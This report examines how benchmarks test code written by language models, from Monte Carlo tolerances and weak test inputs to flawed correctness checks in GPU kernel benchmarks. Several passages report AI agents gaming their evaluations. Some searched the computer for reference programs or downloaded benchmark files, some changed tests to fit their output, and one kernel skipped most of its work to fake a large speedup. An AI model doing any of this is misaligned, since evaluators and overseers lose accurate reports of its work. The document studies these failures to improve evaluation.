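| k | False rejection rate, one test | False rejection rate, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 0.0063% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.000057% | 0.0011% |

In the π example, each point contributes 4 if it lies inside and 0 otherwise, which gives σ = 1.642. With 10,000 points, s is 0.0164, and a band with k = 3 accepts results from 3.092 to 3.191. If the chance of any false rejection across 20 such tests is to stay below 1 percent, each test may reject at most 0.05 percent of correct results, so k must be about 3.5.

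A wider band also lets more faults through. With k = 3, the test catches a fault that shifts the mean by 5s in about 98 percent of runs. For 10,000 points, that shift is 0.082, or 2.6 percent of π. Catching a shift of 0.01 as often requires about 674,000 points.

The harness should take σ from the reference program or from theory, because if σ came from the program under test, a noisier program would get a wider band. If the expected value is itself a Monte Carlo estimate with standard error s₀, the band should use √(s² + s₀²) instead of s. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable, but a correct program whose output falls outside the band with that seed will then fail every time. The test also accepts a program that prints π without simulating anything. If the task requires a simulation, the harness can catch this by running the program with several seeds and checking that the outputs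 vary by about s.

Gandy and Scott (2020), in *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods*, found a way to keep false rejections rare without making every test expensive. Their procedure uses the p-value, the probability that a correct program would deviate at least as much as the tested one did. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Fail the program if the p-value is at most 1.4e-6, and pass it if the p-value is above 0.15.
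2. If the p-value is in between, repeat the test with four times as many samples and a less strict limit for failure.
3. Continue for up to seven rounds.

The procedure rejects a correct program at most once in 100,000 tests and on average needs only 68.5 percent more computation than a single round.

Markov chain Monte Carlo produces each sample by modifying the previous one, so neighbouring samples are usually similar and the true standard error is larger than σ/√N. In a simulation with strongly correlated samples, Gandy and Scott set an older test to reject a correct program 1 percent of the time, but it rejected two correct programs about half the time.

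Gandy and Scott avoid this by running many short, separate chains. For each chain, they draw a parameter from its assumed distribution, generate data from that parameter, and run the program under test for some steps, starting from the same parameter. If the program is correct, the end points are independent of each other and follow the same distribution as the starting parameters. Gandy and Scott applied this test to a 1999 method for counting the sine waves in a noisy signal. The method's formula lacked a factor, and many later papers reused it before other researchers proved the error in 2013. The test rejected the original version in the first round and accepted the corrected one.

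Some faults appear only rarely. If a fault appears in a run with probability p, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. In an example from *ProbTest* (2025), p is 1/1024, and a tester needs 4,004 runs to have a 98 percent chance of seeing the fault.

### How two benchmarks handle random results

One DS-1000 problem asks for 10,000 random numbers between 1 and e whose logarithms are uniformly distributed. Lai and colleagues compare the program's numbers with a set from the reference program, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference, over all values x, between the shares of the two sets that lie below x. The program passes if the difference is at most 0.1.

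This limit is so loose for samples of this size that a correct program has practically no chance of failing. A program that draws ordinary uniform numbers has a gap of about 0.12 and almost always fails. But a program that never returns values above 2.5, when it should go up to e = 2.718, has a gap of only about 0.08 and passes. A limit of 0.03 would catch this fault and reject a correct program only about once in 4,000 tests.

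CORE-Bench derives its limits from repeated runs. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted a numerical answer inside the 95 percent prediction interval,

mean ± t × d × √(1 + 1/n),

where d is the standard deviation of the n runs and t is 4.30 for three runs. The 1 under the root accounts for the randomness of the agent's own run, and the 1/n for the uncertainty in the mean.

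With so few runs, the width of the interval depends heavily on luck. If the three runs give accuracies of 80, 81 and 82 percent, the interval extends from 76.0 to 86.0, wide enough to include many wrong results. If they give 81.0, 81.0 and 81.1, it extends only from 80.7 to 81.3. If all three results are equal, the interval is a single point. This happened in one task whose result was in fact random. After agents failed the task for no apparent reason, Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and only then discovered the randomness.

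Seven of the benchmark's tasks had grading errors, including intervals that did not allow for rounding or floating-point differences. The revised benchmark also accepts answers within NumPy's default `isclose` tolerances of either end of the interval, and unrounded answers where the expected value was rounded.

Even an ideal 95 percent interval rejects one correct answer in 20. Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, partly because Siegel and colleagues had left out papers with highly variable results. A perfect agent would therefore lose about one answer on average. Losing one answer matters more now that the best agents solve nearly every task. In the revised benchmark of 39 tasks, one agent scored 100 percent and the next four scored 97.4 percent, a difference of one task.

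### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. A simple example is the rule

x_new = 4x(1 − x),

starting from a number between 0 and 1. A small error in x doubles at each step on average, so a rounding error of 1.1e-16 reaches the size of x itself after about 53 steps. A program that computes 4x − 4x² instead is equally correct, but its rounding errors differ, and after some 50 steps the two sequences have nothing to do with each other. Quadruple precision, with 113 bits in the significand, only delays this to about step 113.

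No tolerance can separate a correct program from a wrong one at step 1,000. A harness can compare the sequences early, for example after 20 steps, when the difference is still around 1e-10. This misses faults that appear later, so quantities that do not depend on the exact path are worth testing too.

Some of these quantities should stay constant. The total energy of an isolated group of atoms does not change, however chaotically the atoms move, so the harness can check how far the computed energy drifts. This check is good at exposing unsuitable numerical methods. For a weight on a spring, the explicit Euler method from the previous section multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)² at each step, where h is the time step and ω the frequency. With hω = 0.01, the energy grows by a factor of 2.7 in 10,000 steps. The check can miss other errors, because a program that simulates the wrong material can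 still conserve energy.

Averages over a long run or over many runs can catch such a fault. For the rule above, the theoretical long-run mean is 0.5, the variance is 1/8, and successive values are uncorrelated. The mean of 10,000 steps therefore has a standard error of 0.0035, and a band with k = 3 accepts means from 0.489 to 0.511. In most simulations successive values are correlated, so the tester has to estimate the standard error from separate runs.

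*Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?* (Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) used statistics of this kind to test predator-prey simulations that 17 language models from 2024 and 2025 wrote from a detailed specification. The animals move at random on a grid, so no two runs match. The study compared population sizes and average energies over time with those of a validated program. Only GPT-4.1 consistently produced programs that were statistically indistinguishable from the validated one. Many programs ran without errors but produced results that did not match.

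Whether a test can distinguish two programs depends on the number of runs. Suppose the average number of prey varies between runs with a standard deviation of 30, and a tester compares 10 runs of each program. The difference between the two means then has a standard error of 13.4, so a band of three standard errors (k = 3) allows a difference of up to 40. A fault that shifts the average by 20 would usually pass. With 100 runs of each program, the band shrinks to 13, and the test would catch the fault about 96 percent of the time. MultiVeStA, a tool that *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes, sets the number of runs based on the accuracy the tester requests.

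A test can also check a simulation's settings instead of its output. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, had eight models write 240 scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. They ran each script for only 10 steps to see whether it worked. To judge accuracy, they checked whether settings such as the temperature, time step and spacing of the atoms were within set tolerances of target values. On the hardest task, a projectile hitting a metal target, only 1 of 80 scripts was fully correct.

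Chaos cannot affect a comparison of settings, but a list of settings can miss errors and reject good choices. Holbrook and colleagues expect that monitoring the simulation's output will measure accuracy better. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could run the automated checks on its scripts while writing them. One script passed those checks even though it made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in every direction. An expert caught the mistake, which would also have shown up in the simulation's thermodynamic quantities.

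In the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a script that gave the atoms of an aluminium crystal starting velocities for 600 kelvin, although the crystal was supposed to settle at 300. The expert accepted the script. If all atoms start at their resting positions, about half of their kinetic energy soon becomes potential energy, lowering the temperature to roughly 300 kelvin. The script would have failed a check that required a starting temperature of 300 kelvin, but passed a check of the average temperature after the crystal had settled.

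## Test inputs that let wrong programs pass

A harness accepts every program that returns the expected values on its test inputs, whatever the program does elsewhere. Suppose the task is to square a number and the tests use 1, 2 and 3. The function

x² + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

returns 1, 4 and 9 for every value of c. With c = 1 it returns 22 for an input of 4, and a fourth test there would catch it. But multiplying the added term by (x − 4) gives another wrong function, which passes all four tests. No finite number of tests rules out every wrong function.

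Nobody would write this function by accident, so in practice the test inputs need to expose the mistakes that people and language models actually make.

### A wrong integral that passes three tests

The trapezoidal rule estimates the area under a curve from measured points. For each pair of neighbouring points, it multiplies the distance between them by the average of their heights:

area = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) × (yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁) / 2.

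Suppose a program instead computes the average spacing between x values and uses it for every interval. A tester might try evenly spaced points, then a rectangle, then unevenly spaced points on a straight line.

| Test | x | y | Correct program | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Rectangle | 0, 2, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Line, four points | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 8 | 8 |
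| Line, three points | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The wrong program passes the first three tests. With even spacing, the average spacing equals the true spacing. For the rectangle, only the total width matters. The third test has uneven spacings of 1, 2 and 1, but they are symmetric. The program makes the middle interval too narrow and the outer two too wide, and on a straight line these errors cancel exactly. Removing the last point breaks the symmetry and exposes the fault, as would almost any irregular set of numbers.

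### How inputs hide faults

Special structure of this kind is easy to introduce, because people prefer test inputs whose answers they can work out by hand.

| Input | Wrong program that passes |
|---|---|
| Square matrix | swaps the number of rows and the number of columns |
| Symmetric matrix | uses the transposed matrix |
| Starting velocity of zero | leaves out the term for the velocity |
| Time step of 1 | forgets to multiply by the time step |
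| Beam with a square cross-section | swaps the stiffness in the two bending directions |

For example, SciCode tests the Lanczos method with a symmetric matrix. FEM-Bench includes the beam mistake among its known wrong versions, and its tests catch it because every test beam has a different stiffness in each of the two directions.

A wrong program can also pass because there are too few tests. If a fault affects a tenth of all inputs, ten random tests will miss it about 35 percent of the time, and rarer faults need far more tests.

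Inputs that are too small let slow programs finish in time and keep rounding errors harmless. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepMind Code Contests, a large collection of programming contest problems. In the paper's training set, the median public test had only 18 characters, counting input and output together, and the median private test had 24.

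Other tests miss a boundary, a point where the program should start to behave differently. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for statistical graphics. Its function `PolyFit` fits a polynomial to x and y values, and the task was to make it handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both x and y. One generated fix removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed that test but failed when only x had missing values. A more dangerous case would be x and y each missing one value at different positions, because the lengths would match and the function would fit a curve to wrongly paired values without raising an error.

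Finally, a program can return the published answers. The docstring of HumanEval's task about odd elements contains three examples, and a program with three `if` statements would pass tests that used only those. Keeping the tests hidden prevents this. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues published all the tasks in FEM-Bench 2025 but expect to withhold part of later versions, because models may be trained on public tasks.

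### Adding hundreds of tests

EvalPlus, whose comparison rule an earlier section examined, was an early attempt to strengthen a benchmark's inputs automatically. In 2023, Liu and colleagues produced its added tests as follows:

1. ChatGPT receives the reference program, some existing test inputs and an instruction to write difficult new ones. These become the seeds.
2. EvalPlus discards seeds that the task's contract rules out as invalid.
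3. It picks an input at random and changes it according to its type. A number goes up or down by 1. A list loses an item, repeats one, or has an item inserted or replaced with a changed copy. A string loses, repeats or changes a piece.
4. If the new input is valid, it joins the pool, and step 3 starts again.
5. The harness runs the generated program and the reference program on all the inputs and compares their outputs.

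Liu and colleagues report that the average number of tests per task rose about 80-fold, from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k ranged from 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the expanded tests, because ChatGPT's programs contained more mistakes that the original tests had missed. The researchers also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference programs.

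The small random changes in step 3 are good at breaking special structure. If the last x in the even-spacing test becomes 4 instead of 3, the correct area is 16 and the wrong program returns 12.67. A random change could also break the contract by shortening x without shortening y, and a correct program might then fail.

Changes of 1 are much less useful for finding numerical instability. Adding a billion to each number exposes the instability of the one-pass variance formula, but EvalPlus would need about a billion changes per number to do that. Inputs of that size have to come from the seeds, so ChatGPT would have to generate them.

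### Wrong programs in later benchmarks

Benchmarks built from real software have the same problem. In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature in a Python project and writes a patch, a set of code changes. The harness then runs tests that the project's developers wrote. Two widely used subsets are SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks that human reviewers checked.

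Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose where to add new tests and write them. They ran these tests on the developers' fix and on generated patches that had already passed the existing tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case where the results differed. They found the existing tests inadequate in 23 tasks of the Lite version and 26 of the Verified version.

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
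| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Patches that had passed those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Wrong patches among them | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |

The percentages apply only to patches for those tasks. The share of wrong patches among all that passed must be lower unless the remaining tasks also have undetected gaps. That is quite possible, because the method finds only the gaps that GPT-4o's tests happen to hit.

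The harness also read test results from a text log and recorded the wrong test name when a test's name was on one line and its result on the next. Correcting this exposed more wrong patches. Together, the two corrections changed the rank of 40.9 percent of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24.4 percent on the Verified one.

Stronger tests can also reject correct programs, as Chambon and colleagues found in July 2026. They wanted to train models to write faster code, where weak tests are especially harmful because a program can run faster by skipping necessary work. For each problem, they had a language model write ten input generators, drew 15 inputs from each, and kept the inputs on which correct human solutions agreed.

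They measured the effect on 257 problems with solutions already labelled right or wrong. The mean false acceptance rate fell from 8.27 to 2.11 percent, but the share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99 to 89.98 percent. The factor (1 − a − r) from the first section, which scales the difference between two models' scores, fell from 0.917 to 0.879, so by this measure the added tests made the benchmark slightly worse.

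That conclusion holds only if the solutions are labelled correctly. A solution labelled correct may contain a fault that the old tests missed and the new tests caught. A correct solution may also fail because the new input is invalid or the problem allows several answers. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed doubtful tests, solutions and whole problems, and kept 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems. They cite an earlier audit of this collection, CodeContests+, which found that only 67.1 percent of the tests made by changing existing inputs were valid.

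### Measuring tests with planted faults

Wrong programs collected from people or models show which faults a set of tests has missed. Mutation analysis lets a tester look for such gaps before any model has attempted the task. The tester makes many copies of the reference program, each with one small fault (such as < in place of ≤), and counts how many of these mutants the tests reject. EvalPlus changes the inputs rather than the program.

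A more common measure of test quality is code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. The first three tests of the integral execute every line of the wrong program but still miss its fault. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that mutation analysis is the better measure.

The matrix below shows the results, with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test. A 1 means that the test rejects the program.

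| Mutant of the trapezoidal rule | Even spacing | Rectangle | Line, four points | Line, three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the average spacing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the left height instead of the average of two | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves out the last interval | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes negative heights positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last mutant passes every test because none has a negative height, so the tester knows to add one. But if the task guarantees that heights are never negative, this mutant is a correct program, and no valid test could reject it. In numerical code, a mutant also survives if its error is smaller than the tolerance.

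The matrix can also show which tests are redundant. Its rank is the largest number of columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Here the rank is 3, because the columns for even spacing and the four-point line are identical.

The rank limits how many tests are needed. If we choose as many independent columns as the rank allows, every other column is a combination of those. A program that passes the chosen tests has 0 in all their columns, so it must have 0 in the rest and pass those tests too. Three tests are therefore enough here, and fewer may be enough, since the three-point line alone catches every mutant that any of the four tests catches.

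Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* to build TC-Bench, which measures how well language models write tests for contest problems. A test generator scores by rejecting wrong programs that people submitted. Using every wrong submission would be slow, and it would inflate the scores because most contain the same few obvious mistakes.

Luo and colleagues first removed programs that failed more than 80 percent of a problem's official tests, since almost any test catches them. For each problem, they then kept as many of the remaining programs as the rank of the problem's matrix, choosing programs whose failed tests overlap as little as possible. Suppose one program fails only test 2, another fails only test 3, and a third fails both. The rank is 2, and the best choice is the first two programs, which share no failed test.

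The resulting set contains 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, about 11 for each. In the 2025 experiments, the best combination of model and method caught only about 60 percent of them.

The rank describes patterns of failure, which are not the same as bugs. A program that fails tests 2 and 3 may have a mistake of its own, and new inputs might catch the other two programs but miss this one. The limit on the number of tests also holds only for programs in the matrix. If the official tests never use a negative number, mistakes with negative numbers do not appear in the matrix.

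### Language models as testers

Two finite-element benchmarks measure whether models that can write numerical code can also write good tests for it. The finite element method divides an object into small pieces, called elements, and combines their equations to calculate how the whole object deforms. In FEM-Bench, each of ten models wrote 33 functions and, separately, tests for the same functions. The tasks range from dividing a bar into equal pieces to finding the load at which a frame buckles.

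For the test-writing part, the model receives the function's signature and docstring and a description of each test it should write, but not the reference program or the wrong versions. A test gets credit only if the reference program passes it and every wrong version assigned to that test fails.

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote the most correct functions, 29 of 33 in a single run. Over five runs, it solved 30 tasks at least once and 26 every time. GPT-5 wrote the best tests, which earned credit 73.8 percent of the time, but it wrote only 22 correct functions. In the beam stiffness task, both of GPT-5's tests earned credit, but the function it wrote in the same run was wrong.

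The buckling task was the hardest. The three strongest models solved it every time when the prompt supplied all the helper functions, but never when it supplied none. The models could not write the geometric stiffness matrix, which describes how the forces in a beam affect its resistance to bending. An automatic search for better prompts added the formulas for this matrix to the prompt. Both models that Mohammadzadeh and colleagues tried with the new prompt solved the task in all five runs, so the failures came mostly from missing knowledge.

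No model earned any credit for its buckling tests, even when the helper functions were supplied. The wrong versions for this task return all zeros or all ones. Any test that compares the buckling load with the textbook formula would reject both, so such tests probably earned no credit because they also rejected the reference program.

High scores are also less impressive when the wrong versions are this crude. Another task, calculating how a loaded frame deforms, again uses wrong versions that return zeros or ones. A test can reject both by checking a single deflection but might still accept a program with a wrong sign elsewhere. The beam task is more demanding because it includes a wrong version that swaps the bending directions.

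*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) continued this work with 17 harder tasks, including metals that deform permanently, bending plates and vibrating structures. Fifteen models attempted each task five times. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Correct functions | Credit for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
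| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer but a mediocre tester, while GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third in testing although only about half its functions were correct. One task asked for the shape functions of a triangular plate element, which describe how displacement varies inside it. Only 4 of 75 attempts succeeded, yet seven models got full credit for their tests. A tester can check properties that shape functions must have without being able to derive the functions. Fable showed the reverse pattern on the plate-bending tasks, where its tests earned no credit and those of GPT-6 Astra earned 65 to 75 percent.

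The models could not run code in these experiments, but Hamdi and colleagues also ran six models as agents that could test and revise their programs before submitting them. In early trials, some agents tried to find the reference programs on the computer, so the researchers isolated the more capable of their two agent systems. That system still had internet access, and some agents downloaded files from the public FEM-Bench repository, which contained the earlier tasks.

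The agents submitted 249 programs that failed the benchmark's tests. All of these agents had checked their work in some way, and Hamdi and colleagues classified what was wrong with the checks. A program can appear in several rows.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant inputs or outputs untested | 182 (73.1%) | tests used only a unit cube |
| Only general properties checked | 175 (70.3%) | agent took a symmetric stiffness matrix as evidence that the method was right |
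| Test and program share a mistake | 71 (28.5%) | both misinterpret the same material parameter |
| Test changed to fit the output | 30 (12.0%) | agent replaced a correct expected stress |
| Program changed after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | untested edit made accumulated plastic strain negative |
| Check too loose | 11 (4.4%) | tolerance was larger than the expected displacement, so 0 would pass |

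Three language models classified the programs and agreed completely on only 104 of them. A fourth model decided the rest, so the percentages are approximate.

A unit cube is a natural first test for a finite-element program, but it can hide a serious fault. The program calculates each element on a standard cube and uses a matrix, the Jacobian, to convert the result to the element's real shape. For a unit cube aligned with the axes, this matrix has the same number along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A program that transposes the matrix, or ignores everything off the diagonal, still gets the right answer for this cube. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one of its programs only on such a cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh.

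Hamdi and colleagues then gave the testing to a separate agent. The tester could run the program but not read its code, kept its tests from one version to the next, and decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct. The pair's estimated chance of succeeding three times in a row was 88.8 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for Astra and 79.4 percent for Fable when each wrote its program in a single response. The study did not test either model working alone as an agent, so some of the gain may come from being able to run the code.

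In one case with the roles reversed, Fable wrote a program for a rubber-like material that stretches a great deal. The program matched an exact solution to about 1.4e-11, but the material deforms uniformly in that solution, which hid two faults. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, which left 4 failures. Astra then moved every boundary point by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved by that amount too, but one did not, and Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all of Astra's tests, which by then numbered 27, and the benchmark's own tests.

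## What the checks on generated GPU kernels miss

A GPU, or graphics processor, runs thousands of threads at once. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. In a kernel that adds two arrays, each thread might add one pair of elements. Threads work in blocks of up to 1,024, and threads in the same block can share fast memory and wait for one another at a barrier. Companies spend a lot of money running the kernels behind neural networks, and many now use language models to write faster ones.

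Benchmarks of generated kernels score speed as well as correctness, so a kernel that skips part of its work can rank above a correct one if it still passes the correctness check.

### KernelBench and its check

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks: 100 single operations such as a matrix product, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete network architectures. Each prompt gives the model a PyTorch program and the function that generates its test inputs, including the array sizes and the range of values. The model has to return a faster program that computes the same thing. A common way to make a program faster is to fuse operations. To add a constant to an array, for example, PyTorch normally runs one kernel, writes the result to memory, and reads it back for the next operation. A fused kernel does both operations before it writes anything to memory.

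The harness draws five random inputs, usually between 0 and 1, runs the generated program and the PyTorch program on them, and compares the outputs with `allclose`, so it stores no expected values. It also times both programs. The main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the generated program passes and runs more than p times as fast as the PyTorch one.

In early 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1 percent of 56 single-operation tasks in tests by Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*

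KernelBench originally set both atol and rtol to 0.01 for every number format. A later version uses 1e-4 for single precision and keeps 0.01 for the 16-bit formats.

### Outputs far below the tolerance

One single-operation task computes the softmax of rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row add up to 1, so they average 1/393,216, or 2.5e-6. With inputs between 0 and 1, even the largest output is about 4.0e-6. The original tolerance allows a difference of slightly more than 0.01, about 4,000 times the average output, so a kernel that returns all zeros passes. It also passes with the later tolerance of 1e-4, which is still 40 times the average output.

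The problem gets worse as rows get longer, because the shares get smaller. Du and colleagues calculate that the original check can miss a relative error of 39 percent when a row has 64 numbers. With 393,216 numbers, it can miss an error 2,500 times as large as the correct value.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 60 single-operation tasks and found four where an output of all zeros passes at a tolerance of 0.01 and two where it passes at 1e-4. Two kernels in their own results had passed the softmax task because of this weakness. The task used bfloat16, so its tolerance was 0.01. One kernel computed a separate softmax for each 1,024-number piece of a row, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. It still passed, ran 1.741 times as fast as PyTorch, and counted as the researchers' best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and recorded a speedup of 283. The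 researchers investigated it because no kernel could move the data that fast.

The smaller tolerance would have caught the first kernel, whose outputs were near 0.001, but not the second. Both kernels appeared in ordinary sampling from a model, not in the output of a system searching for weaknesses in the check.

Agarwal and colleagues propose three additional checks:

- The norm of the error must be below 2 percent of the norm of the expected output, and the largest error below 5 percent of the largest expected value.
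- The kernel must fill about as much of its output as the reference program does.
- The output must have any property that the operation guarantees, such as softmax rows that add up to 1.

They write that any one of these checks would have caught both kernels. But the first kernel filled its whole output, so the second check should have missed it. The other two checks catch both kernels and also reject an output of all zeros, which has a relative error of 100 percent.

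### Inputs between 0 and 1

Some faults don't change the outputs for these inputs. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0, so a kernel that leaves it out returns the right answer whenever its inputs are positive. Softmax without overflow protection also works on these inputs.

In other tasks the output does not depend on the input at all. Zhu and colleagues note that the mean of a softmax over n numbers is always 1/n, and that ReLU(x − 2) is always 0 when x is below 1. Drawing a thousand random inputs instead of five would not help with any of these cases.

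Zhu and colleagues had o3-mini write additional tests, which they checked by hand. By their count, KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percent. Some of the additional faults came from array shapes and memory layouts that the original tests never used.

### Ten thousand planted faults

Du and colleagues measured what the original check misses by applying mutation analysis, with both tolerances at 0.01:

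1. A language model wrote a plain CUDA program (CUDA is NVIDIA's language for GPUs) for each of 188 tasks from the first two levels. The researchers kept only programs that matched the PyTorch reference.
2. A set of 124 rules inserted one fault at a time, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. This produced 10,303 mutants.
3. The researchers removed 1,594 mutants that did not compile and 456 that were duplicates or equivalent to the original.
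4. For each remaining mutant, they looked for an input on which the correct program passes and the mutant fails. They found one for 7,384 mutants, and only these count in the results. The other 869 may be harmless, or may have faults that no numerical comparison can reveal.

KernelBench's own five inputs detected 6,136 of the 7,384 faults and missed 1,248, or 16.9 percent. The share missed varies greatly with the type of fault.

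| Type of fault | Example | Detectable faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | plus instead of minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | swaps two axes of an array | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | handles ties in a maximum differently | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | skips the end of an array | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | leaves out a barrier | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | keeps a running total in half precision | 271 | 78.6% |

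(The rows add up to 7,362, slightly fewer than the total the study gives elsewhere.)

The checks miss boundary faults because the test array sizes are multiples of the block size. Suppose a kernel uses blocks of 256 threads, one thread per element, and rounds the number of blocks down instead of up. An array of 1,024 elements needs exactly four blocks, so the mistake has no effect. An array of 1,000 elements needs 3.9 blocks, so the faulty kernel runs only three and ignores the last 232 elements.

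When a barrier is missing, one thread may read a value before another has written it, so the result depends on which thread is faster. On small, regular workloads, the write usually happens first and the result is correct.

The miss rate for precision faults depends heavily on one rule, which stores a number in half precision. This rule produced 183 of the 271 precision faults, and the check missed 169 of those 183. Rounding to half precision changes a normal-sized number by at most 0.05 percent, which a tolerance of 1 percent is meant to allow. Such a fault therefore becomes serious mainly when a number exceeds about 65,500 and overflows. The check missed a smaller share of boundary faults but almost twice as many in total, about 397 compared with 213 precision faults.

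The overall rate of 16.9 percent is also not the probability that a wrong kernel from a language model passes, because the rules insert a fault wherever the code allows it and models may make quite different mistakes. To check how realistic the inserted faults were, Du and colleagues had a model write optimised kernels for 60 tasks. Only three were wrong, of which one did not compile and two had faults that resembled the inserted boundary faults and arithmetic or semantic faults. Three examples are too few to estimate how common each type is.

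In 48 complete architectures, the check missed 17.3 percent of the detectable faults. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers searched less thoroughly for inputs that reveal faults. The check missed faults early in a network more often than faults near its output, since later layers can shrink or hide an error.

### Inputs that are too harsh

More extreme inputs can make correct kernels fail. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 numbers with magnitudes of about a million, half of them negative. Neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.06 apart, so two correct kernels that add in different orders can easily disagree by more than 0.01. If the positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the expected sum is close to 0 and the original tolerance allows a difference of only about 0.01, so one of the two kernels fails.

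If all the numbers are positive, their sum is about 4 billion and the tolerance grows to 40 million, so the rounding error stays within it. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in a test that combined 4,096 terms. Multiplying inputs of mixed sign by 300 made a correct kernel fail, but it passed with much larger inputs that all had the same sign. They therefore discard every input on which the correct program fails, and use inputs of the same sign when they need large values.

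Du and colleagues also tested a form of fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied random inputs. They based it on *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) and let the magnitude of the input values vary by a factor of a million. It detected 86.2 percent of a slightly larger set of faults but rejected correct kernels 107 times. This result is weak evidence about Sarkar's own tool, because Du and colleagues reconstructed the tool from the paper. Sarkar describes varying the shapes of the arrays, uses a more accurate reference program, and reports no false rejections.

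Du and colleagues had earlier made a similar mistake with KernelBench-Verified. Before they knew its exact settings, they guessed that its large inputs were about 10,000 times the normal size, and correct kernels failed at that size. The real factor was 3, which is safe.

### Two chosen inputs

The mutation study also recorded which inputs detected which faults. Du and colleagues used this record to choose a small set of inputs for each task. At each step, they added the input that detected the most faults not yet detected by the set.

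To see whether the chosen inputs would also detect new faults, they chose inputs using half of each task's mutants and measured how well those inputs detected the other half.

| Inputs per task | All faults | Faults held out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 official random inputs | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

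The study counts only faults that at least one of its inputs detects, so a large enough selection of those inputs must detect 100 percent of them. The held-out figures are a fairer test, although they come from the same rules and tasks.

A good pair of test inputs usually has one random input and one that targets a particular weakness, such as a single very large value in the last row. The random input is still necessary because an array with many zeros can hide indexing faults, since a kernel that reads the wrong element will probably read another zero.

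A language model wrote the targeted inputs. To find out what information it needs, Du and colleagues tested inputs on 1,154 faults that the official inputs had missed. Random fuzzing detected 21.6 percent of them. Inputs from a model told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs detected 42.9 percent, and this rose to 61.0 percent when the prompt described the types of fault and the safe range of magnitudes. Showing the model actual faults gave 57.3 percent, perhaps because its inputs followed those examples too closely. However, the 61.0 percent result came from more attempts per task, so the small difference between the last two results may not reflect the prompts.

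### When speed is the score

Zhang and colleagues built KernelBench-Verified to find out how much of the reported speedup is real. They tested seven models in May 2026, generated five programs per task and counted the fastest one that passed. A hidden test suite ran each program on the normal inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The tolerance was 1e-3 for single precision.

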